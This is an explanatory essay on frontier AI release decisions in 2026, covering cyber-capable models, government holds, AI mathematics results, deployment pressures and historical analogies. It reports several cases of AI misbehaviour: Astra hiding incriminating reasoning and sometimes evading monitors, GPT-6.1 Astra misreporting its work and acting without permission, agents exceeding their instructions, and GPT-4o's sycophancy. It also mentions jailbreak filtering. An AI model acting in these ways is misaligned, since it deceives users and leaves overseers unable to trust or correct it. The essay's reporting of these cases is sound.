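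The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocks routine programming requests more often.

Defenders probably lost more than they gained from this episode. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that more than 50 security leaders warned in a letter that the restrictions would make it harder to find and fix flaws, while hackers went on using other AI tools.

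Anthropic objected to the procedure as well as the facts. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily other people could discover them. On June 12, Anthropic and the government had no shared standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify recalling a model.

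### GPT-5.6 gets a short preview

Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI had its new GPT-5.6 series of models ready. It showed the government its plans before launch and, at the government's request, began the release on June 26 with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, traces the request to concerns at the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Officials were to approve customers case by case. They reportedly hoped that US intelligence agencies could identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the models. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the models after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives.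 The general release followed on July 9.

OpenAI's own framework would not have required this wait. OpenAI rated the strongest of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity rather than Critical, and had already strengthened its safeguards. The reported concern was also about such models' general capabilities rather than a particular test result. OpenAI complied with the request but said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

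There was very little established procedure. An executive order President Trump signed in June was supposed to create a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government 30 days before release, but OpenAI and officials were still working out how it would operate.

The preview can't have been much help to people who repair software, because it lasted 13 days and Anthropic estimates that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

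### Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Acting without proof was sensible, because a company that waits for proof may spend weeks handling a dangerous model under ordinary security.

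OpenAI paused only some of its work, in response to two events. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Astra was not involved in that incident. After the August finding, OpenAI also suspended any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. It says the new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research.

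OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

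OpenAI released Astra two days after this announcement, which was consistent with its framework because OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the attempts that the model doesn't refuse, roughly one in twelve in these tests.

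One of those other layers, monitoring, had become weaker in some ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI still found Astra better behaved overall, and extended monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

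OpenAI let anyone use Astra for ordinary work but first gave its advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. Most defenders therefore gained less from Astra on its first day than customers in other fields did.

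OpenAI's conditions for releasing Astra covered misuse by people and unauthorized actions by Astra. None of them concerned whether maintainers could repair flaws as fast as Astra's users found them.

### Finding flaws became easier than fixing them

A delay helps defenders most if they have the model, or something similar, while attackers do not. The four restrictions differed considerably in how well they met that standard.

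| Model | Who restricted access | Period | Days | Who had access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 7 to the release of Fable 5 on June 9 | 63 | About 50 organizations, then about 200 |
| Fable 5 | US government | June 12 to July 1 | 19 | No customers |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | June 26 to July 9 | 13 | A small group of partners |
| Astra | OpenAI | August 7 to September 3 | 27 | OpenAI and outside testers |

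(Astra's period starts with the public warning. Some of those 27 days might have gone into preparing the release anyway.)

Only the first restriction gave defenders a substantial head start. How well they could use it depended heavily on who had to make the repairs. Companies with paid engineers seem to have coped fairly well. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. Businesses also used an older, publicly available Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

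Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May 22 the company had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic pointed out that it was still early then. The usual convention is to wait 90 days before making a flaw public, so that the maintainer has time to repair it and users can update. But little had improved by the autumn. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard shows that by November 2 the company had reported 5,087 flaws, of all severities, to 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about one in eight. About 28,000 more possible flaws were awaiting review.

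The trend is more informative than the totals. Anthropic's public records listed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches around the start of September, according to Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Over roughly the next two months, Anthropic's models found another 11,813 possible flaws while maintainers produced 208 more patches, or about 57 new findings for every new patch. At that rate of patching, fixing only the flaws that maintainers already knew about would take roughly three and a half years.

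This calculation is crude. Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch, some reports are wrong, and maintainers will reasonably decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. The backlog may also be less dangerous than it looks. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found discrepancies in the data. For example, the dashboard showed 421 patches, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. But even if half the findings were worthless, maintainers would still be falling behind.

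Garrity also noticed that other people had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If independent researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers probably can too, so leaving findings in a queue does not keep them secret. A nine-week head start was useful, but much of the world's shared software needed far longer to repair.

### The mathematics arrives in bulk

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Astra had also solved or substantially advanced mathematics problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI had spent August assessing whether Astra's hacking ability made it too dangerous to release, but its framework did not require a comparable review of how the model's mathematical ability would affect mathematicians.

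In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Around August 1, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each of the ten results solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem.

According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI put the computing cost of each of the ten results at under $2,000, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. If it had solved one problem in ten, the cost per solution, including failed attempts, would be closer to $20,000, which is still much less than a young researcher's annual salary.

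On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes two of the most striking in *The Mathocalypse* (2026): a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers and a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies.

OpenAI's algorithm multiplies two numbers of *n* digits in very slightly fewer steps than the best earlier method, which takes about *n* log *n*. The method children learn in school takes about *n*². For numbers with a million digits, and ignoring constant factors, that means a trillion steps for the school method and about 20 million for the best earlier one. David Harvey, a mathematician who helped devise the earlier method, wrote in a note on OpenAI's algorithm that *n* log *n* was widely believed to be the best possible. The new algorithm shows that this belief was wrong, though the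 improvement may never matter to anyone multiplying actual numbers.

The second result soon led to another. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that on November 24 OpenAI settled the fewest steps needed for the Fourier transform, in the standard model of such calculations. The minimum is about *n* times the square root of log *n*, or some 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million in the million-item example.

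### Whether a solved problem is a plain gain

The advances in mathematics seem to bring broad benefits with little immediate risk. Everyone can use a proof without leaving less for others, and Axios notes that such abilities could speed up discoveries in medicine, engineering and other fields that depend on mathematics. Unlike a software flaw, a new theorem doesn't need a patch, and a wrong proof is unlikely to hurt anyone before somebody finds the mistake. OpenAI also wrote the ten August proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so verifying them needn't depend on human referees.

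Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, took a different view on September 11. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

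The number of solved problems used to be a reasonably good proxy for understanding, because a person who solved a famous problem generally had to invent ideas, and then taught them to students and used them elsewhere. If a company can obtain the solution without anybody learning the ideas, the number of solved problems can rise quickly while understanding hardly changes.

Tao does not think that mathematics is finished. The Decoder reports Tao's warning that a shortage of proofs could become an overload, with results arriving faster than people can review them. The community would then have to decide which results matter and how to present them. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, according to the magazine Plus, Tao suggested giving more credit for checking proofs and explaining them clearly. (Nobody, Tao pointed out, wins a medal for peer review.)

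Those who welcome the results could reasonably answer that understanding can come later, since people can study a machine's proof just as they study one by a long-dead mathematician. OpenAI says its May disproof has already inspired further work. But somebody has to do the studying, and graduate students and postdocs are best placed to spend years on it.

Many early-career mathematicians are wondering whether to leave academia. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, so the figure mostly leaves out the effect of the largest release. The survey measured expectations rather than lost jobs, and worried people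 may have been more likely to respond. Still, if even half of those pessimists are right, there will be fewer people to help others understand AI proofs, and the gain from each solved problem will be smaller.

The loss can be personal as well as professional. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer-support company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In 2024 van Doorn took six months off work to do mathematics, partly because it might be the last chance to finish some projects before AI became better at them. Henry Yuen, a theoretical computer scientist, spent a couple of years of graduate school on a question about games whose players share quantum entanglement. One of the ten August results dealt with the same question. Yuen (2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings", beginning with "Wow", in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*.

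### Too many papers, and whose name goes on them

The overload that worries Tao had reached arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review. From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

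Submissions rose to 42,152 in October despite the cap, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data isn't enough to tell. It was always likely to have a limited effect, because it limits the number of papers per person but not the number of people submitting. If AI lets twice as many people write a paper, submissions can double without anyone exceeding the limit.

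Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about who should get credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, calls for action on the challenges of using AI in mathematical research. The declaration reserves credit for humans, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

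Credit for AI proofs matters partly because universities hire and promote mathematicians for what they have proved. It also matters to the people whose earlier work made an AI proof possible. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the quantum theory describing the carriers of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of outside experts, accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on.

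### What each field had ready

People in software security had been preparing for years, though not always for a sudden jump in AI capability. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came near the Critical level, and the convention of giving maintainers 90 days' private notice is older still. Government testers were already examining models before release, and Anthropic had money to spend, including $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. These arrangements determined who got the models and when, but did much less to help the volunteers who had to repair the software. Neither OpenAI's threshold nor the government's order accounted for how many reports a maintainer can handle.

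Mathematics journals, referees and arXiv's moderators were used to human rates of output. The field's leaders responded quickly, but with declarations that no company had to follow. The medallists published their declaration 25 days before OpenAI's largest release. OpenAI offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, which helps them take part in the new way of working but gives them no extra time to prepare for it.

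There is little public sign that OpenAI consulted the mathematics profession about the timing or size of its releases. Yuen's post, from the day after Willison wrote about the August results, reads like the reaction of someone who had no warning. OpenAI did draw on individual experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the May disproof, and the committee on the quantum theory proof gave its verdict a few weeks after the proof came out. In both cases the experts mainly judged whether the mathematics was correct.

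Software maintainers get private notice of a flaw because publishing it too early can help attackers. No attacker is waiting for a theorem, so mathematicians have a weaker claim to private notice, and a company that told a few of them early would give those few an advantage over their colleagues. But notice would do little harm in most cases. A student about to spend three years on a problem would benefit greatly from knowing that a solution was coming in three months, and few people would suffer from waiting three months for it.

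## Where does the pressure to deploy come from, and does it change decisions?

Delaying a useful model for three months is usually harder than holding back a theorem for as long, because customers are eager for the model and hardly anyone is waiting to buy the theorem. The developer may also face pressure from investors, competitors, governments and its own staff. Some of these groups want a general release, while others want early access for themselves or would be content if the model never left the company.

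### Revenue and investors

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing on November 2, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million. It disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs sales to keep growing fast, which probably requires new models.

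Anthropic had also raised expectations. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in September, the company was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. The sale brought in $81 billion, and trading began on November 19.

But investors don't always punish delay. When Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was postponing the training of its next model, its shares rose 15.9% in a day (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions unconfirmed rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and these rumours may also have moved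 the price.

### Rivals' releases

Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead by about half. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that the company's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals and of open-weight models.

In June, Anthropic again objected to pausing alone and called for several leading companies to pause together, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Such an agreement would still be fragile because training runs are easy to conceal and, as Anthropic put it, "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

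Rivalry also makes late warnings harder to act on. In February 2025, senior safety staff at Anthropic told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. The model was days from release, and Bloomberg Businessweek describes a company rushing to keep up with competitors. Testers often can't assess a model properly until it is nearly finished, when a delay would disrupt the launch most.

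### Governments that want an advantage

There is less evidence that governments push companies to release models. The usual argument is about national rivalry, and Amodei (2026) uses it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." But this is a reason to build powerful models rather than release them, since a government could get much of the military or intelligence benefit without letting the public use them.

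National rivalry seems to create more pressure to train models than to release them. President Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary system that lets the government examine a model before the developer's other trusted partners get it (Internet Governance Project, 2026). American officials also held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Patients, scientists and the code of AlphaFold 3

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he lost his father to an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. Patients like his father have the strongest claim to faster deployment. But they are hard to organize because, unlike scientists who know exactly which tool they can't get, they can rarely know which delayed tool would have saved them.

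AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins and how they interact with other molecules. *Nature* published the paper on it in May 2024, without the model's code. Scientists could use the model only through a website and for non-commercial work, and they could not use it to predict how proteins would behave in the presence of potential drugs. DeepMind said that this arrangement balanced research access against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story that Human Progress republished. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

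In an open letter to *Nature*, researchers objected that DeepMind had published pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run, and that turning it into working software would take months. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature* replied that it considers many factors, including biosecurity, when deciding whether authors must share code. By May 28 the letter had more than 1,000 signatures. Meanwhile, one research group had started to rebuild the model from the pseudocode, according to the trade magazine GEN.

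DeepMind yielded quickly. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind executive, promised on social media that academics would be able to download the model within six months. A commentary published by ASBMB, the American biochemists' society, welcomed the promise but objected that a social media post was not binding. DeepMind kept the promise and released the code on November 11, 2024. It allowed only non-commercial use, and scientists had to apply for the model's weights and wait two or three days for approval, as Tom (2024) told a University of California mailing list that day.

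This is one of the few cases where pressure visibly changed a decision, because DeepMind stated its position before and after the protest. The scientists had unusual advantages, including a journal to appeal to and a credible plan to build a substitute. Their success suggests that biosecurity was not the main obstacle, since nobody is likely to have learned much about the biosecurity risks in those few days. DeepMind gave up control over academic use but kept other drug companies out, which was presumably what mattered most to it commercially.

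### Staff who want the model themselves

People who build AI models also rely on them. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, Quartz reports. People often misjudge their own productivity, but even a mistaken belief that AI helps this much would make them want the next model as soon as possible.

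This pressure is for internal deployment, and general release does little to relieve it. If a company has limited computing power, customers may even compete with its researchers for use of a new model. A developer can therefore satisfy its staff while delaying public release, which would widen the lead of those who already have the best systems.

### GPT-4o and the favourable numbers

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the mistake in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

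Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the existing version. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It decided to launch the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

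OpenAI's A/B test results were also less independent of training than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the tests included the same kind of rating among their measures, so a model that learned to please users in training would tend to please them in the tests too. This is a serious problem for anyone judging a beneficial jump, because satisfied users may quickly provide evidence of benefit, while the only early sign of harm may be a few experts' discomfort.

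OpenAI does not mention competitors or revenue in its account of the decision. The case is good evidence that apparent user demand can override doubts, but not that OpenAI was rushing to beat a rival. OpenAI promised that in future, concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good.

Press reports about testing times provide more direct evidence of haste. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Greater efficiency may explain some of the reduction, but probably not all of it, since people still have to investigate surprising results.

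### OpenAI cancels a launch

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

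*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions.

OpenAI cancelled the model but kept using the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 29, according to the log in OpenAI (2026), it added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation covering "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. It also planned to move on to future models that it expected to be more capable than the cancelled one.

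OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, so the commercial pressure evidently wasn't overwhelming. But a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared such a model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. There was also pressure towards caution, because industry executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, following a summer of incidents involving AI agents.

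### Anthropic slows down

News accounts of Anthropic's November slowdown differed partly because Amodei's essay described several measures. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him on a pause in general releases but conflates it with the separate delay in training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two.

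| Measure | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Sales of existing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on November 9 |
| Limits on internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Restricted use of that model |
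| Delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining | Better protection of its weights, and better alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) | Smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay |
| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones | More time to study the new model | The same research with older models |

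Amodei says that no security incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which reduces its capacity to develop new models. In June, Anthropic had seemed sceptical of unilateral steps like this one, although a delay of a few weeks gives up much less of a lead than an indefinite pause.

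Competition may have affected the size of these measures more than the decision to adopt them. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14. The difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough public measure of how far a company departs from its own advice when its rivals aren't bound by it. (It is only rough, because Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may extend it.)

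Restraint can also bring commercial rewards. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that competitors then became more interested in those practices. The company also faced public criticism. On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on AI that builds more capable AI.

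Both Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about faults in their models or safeguards. Neither said it was holding a model back to give hospitals, courts or schools time to prepare. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence about what they would do with a model that passed every safety test but was still likely to be destabilizing.

### Employees who doubt that their best models can be released

Some of the pressure inside companies is now against release. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the implications of releasing these models feared that executives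 would put profits first.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small minority of the staff. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

One option under debate is for companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell products or publish results based on them. This could satisfy customers who want a proof or a drug candidate rather than the model itself, and staff could keep using the model for research. It would also leave a few companies to decide which problems the best systems work on.

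### Decisions that leave no public trace

The public record is a biased sample of what companies decide. Suppose a company makes twenty launch decisions in a year. In four of them, commercial pressure leads it to cut a week of testing, and in another it cancels the launch and announces that it has done so. Outsiders will see the cancellation but not the four cuts to testing. Leaks correct this a little, but they are biased too, because employees who are unhappy with a decision have more reason to talk to a reporter.

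It is also hard to know what a company would have done without the pressure. OpenAI might have released the GPT-4o update even without competitors, since it misread its own tests. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then pause to work on safety. If so, the company may have intended some slowdown all along, whatever investors or protesters wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are "not obvious."

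Better records would make it easier to tell whether pressure changes launch decisions. Safety staff could write down when they think a model will be ready before executives set a launch date, and an outsider could later compare the two dates across many launches. Anthropic has already given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. The public would have much better evidence if evaluators could also see launch recommendations and publish how often executives overruled them.

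## What happened when earlier beneficial technologies arrived suddenly?

Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company decided to launch a product, but inquiries, lawsuits and archives have had decades to expose the decisions behind older technologies. Five of those technologies did a great deal of good but also caused serious problems. Insulin and the first polio vaccine had production faults. Nuclear reactors gave countries the means to make a bomb. High-yield crops had side effects that built up slowly, and a cure for hepatitis C cost so much that public insurers rationed it.

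### Insulin, 1922–1923

Before insulin, doctors could do little for severe diabetes except keep patients on a near-starvation diet. On January 11, 1922, a doctor at Toronto General Hospital gave Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old who weighed 29 kilograms, an extract of animal pancreas from the laboratory of Frederick Banting and Charles Best. It barely helped, and it caused an abscess. Twelve days later the hospital tried a purer extract made by the biochemist James Collip, and Thompson's blood sugar fell from 520 to 120 milligrams per decilitre. Six more patients responded in February.

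Collip could make enough for a hospital ward but not for a continent. De Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez (2022), in *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy*, describe how he tried to scale up production at Toronto's Connaught Laboratories between March and May. He failed because the extract kept losing its potency. His colleague John Macleod announced the discovery to American physicians on May 3, while patients in critical condition were waiting for a drug that had already worked and that nobody could reliably make. (Doctors later had to ration penicillin for similar reasons.)

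The University of Toronto turned to the American drug company Eli Lilly. Under an agreement of May 31, Lilly got exclusive rights to insulin in the United States and Latin America for one experimental year. In return, it had to give Toronto 28% of every approved lot for free and sell it another 12% at cost, so the university controlled 40% of the output. Lilly's chemist George Walden then found that adjusting the acidity of the solution made the insulin settle out and left most of the impurities behind. By the winter of 1923, the company was making 80,000 to 90,000 units a week.

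The University of Toronto also used patents to control quality. *The insulin market reaches 100* (Beran, Gale and Yudkin, 2022) reports that Lilly's research director, George Clowes, had advised the university to take out a defensive patent before profiteers did. The inventors gave up their rights for one Canadian dollar each. The university's Insulin Committee then gave free licences to manufacturers that met its quality standards and agreed to share what they learned. A patent holder can refuse a careless manufacturer without waiting for a government to pass a law.

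Early insulin extracts varied in strength, so doctors could not safely prescribe them by volume. Too little insulin leaves diabetes untreated, and too much can kill. For quality control, the committee therefore defined a unit of insulin as the amount that lowers the blood sugar of a two-kilogram rabbit to 0.045% within four hours. A commission of the League of Nations approved this definition in July 1923 and set the unit for patients at a third of that amount.

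The partnership nearly broke down that year. Lilly wanted to extend its exclusive rights and to patent Walden's process, which was so much better than Toronto's that the company could have monopolized insulin in the Americas. Toronto refused. It authorized Britain's Medical Research Council to supervise production in England and encouraged an American team with a similar process to seek a rival patent. Lilly eventually assigned Walden's patent to the university.

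These controls seem to have worked well for a long time. By the 1930s Lilly was selling insulin at 3.5% of its original price. But the controls did not apply to the modified insulins that companies developed decades later, and the US price of one of these rose from $21 a vial in 1999 to $322 in 2019.

Patients might have had insulin sooner. In 1907 the Berlin doctor Georg Zülzer gave his own pancreatic extract to a six-year-old boy with severe diabetes. The boy improved but died after Zülzer ran out of extract. Zülzer's first sponsor withdrew because patients had fevers and other toxic reactions. His second sponsor, the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, produced a cleaner extract, but it gave many of the test dogs convulsions.

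A new blood test showed in 1914 that the extract worked, but the dose was too high and the dogs had convulsed from low blood sugar. Roche cancelled the project that year, worried about the war, the danger of low blood sugar and the close supervision that patients would need. These worries were reasonable, and Toronto's doctors later had to manage low blood sugar too. Still, people with severe diabetes waited more than seven years for another team to make a usable extract.

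### The polio vaccine and the Cutter incident, 1955

On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had succeeded in a large field trial. The US Public Health Service licensed six manufacturers the same day. It could act this quickly because it had published provisional requirements eleven months earlier, which let companies make and store vaccine while they waited for the result.

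According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), officials heard on April 25 of a paralysed child in Chicago, and the next day of five suspected polio cases in California. All six children had received vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories. On April 27 the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company did so at once. The next day he ordered closer surveillance of polio among vaccinated people nationwide.

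The surveillance team had strong evidence within a month. It counted 69 polio cases among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, or 17 per 100,000. Among nearly five million who had received other companies' vaccine, the rate was below 1 per 100,000. In 43 of the 55 Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb.

The virus also spread to unvaccinated people. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* gives a later count of 260 cases, made up of 94 vaccine recipients, 126 of their relatives and 40 other contacts. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the incident left 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead.

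Salk's method used formaldehyde to make the virus harmless, and its designers believed the process itself left a wide margin of safety. A hypothetical example shows how that belief could be wrong. Suppose a dose starts with 10 million live virus particles and formaldehyde cuts the number tenfold each day. After 7 days, one live particle is left per dose, and after 13 days, one dose in a million contains any. Now suppose the last particles sit inside clumps that formaldehyde penetrates slowly, so that from day 7 the number falls tenfold only every two days. On day 13, one dose in a thousand would still contain live virus. Among 400,000 children, about 400 would receive live virus, when otherwise probably none would.

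If one dose in 1,000 contained live virus, a laboratory that tested 100 doses would miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The real tests had similar limits, and the Public Health Service concluded that laboratories needed large samples and closely controlled conditions to detect small amounts of surviving virus.

Federal scientists had also relied mostly on paperwork. They finished their own cell-culture tests on only about half the lots before releasing the vaccine. The manufacturers' records covered only the lots they wanted to sell and "gave no information concerning lots discarded". Manufacturers had fairly often found live virus in batches that should have been safe by then. The records of those rejected batches would have given officials good reason to doubt the process, and asking for them might have delayed the vaccine by a few days.

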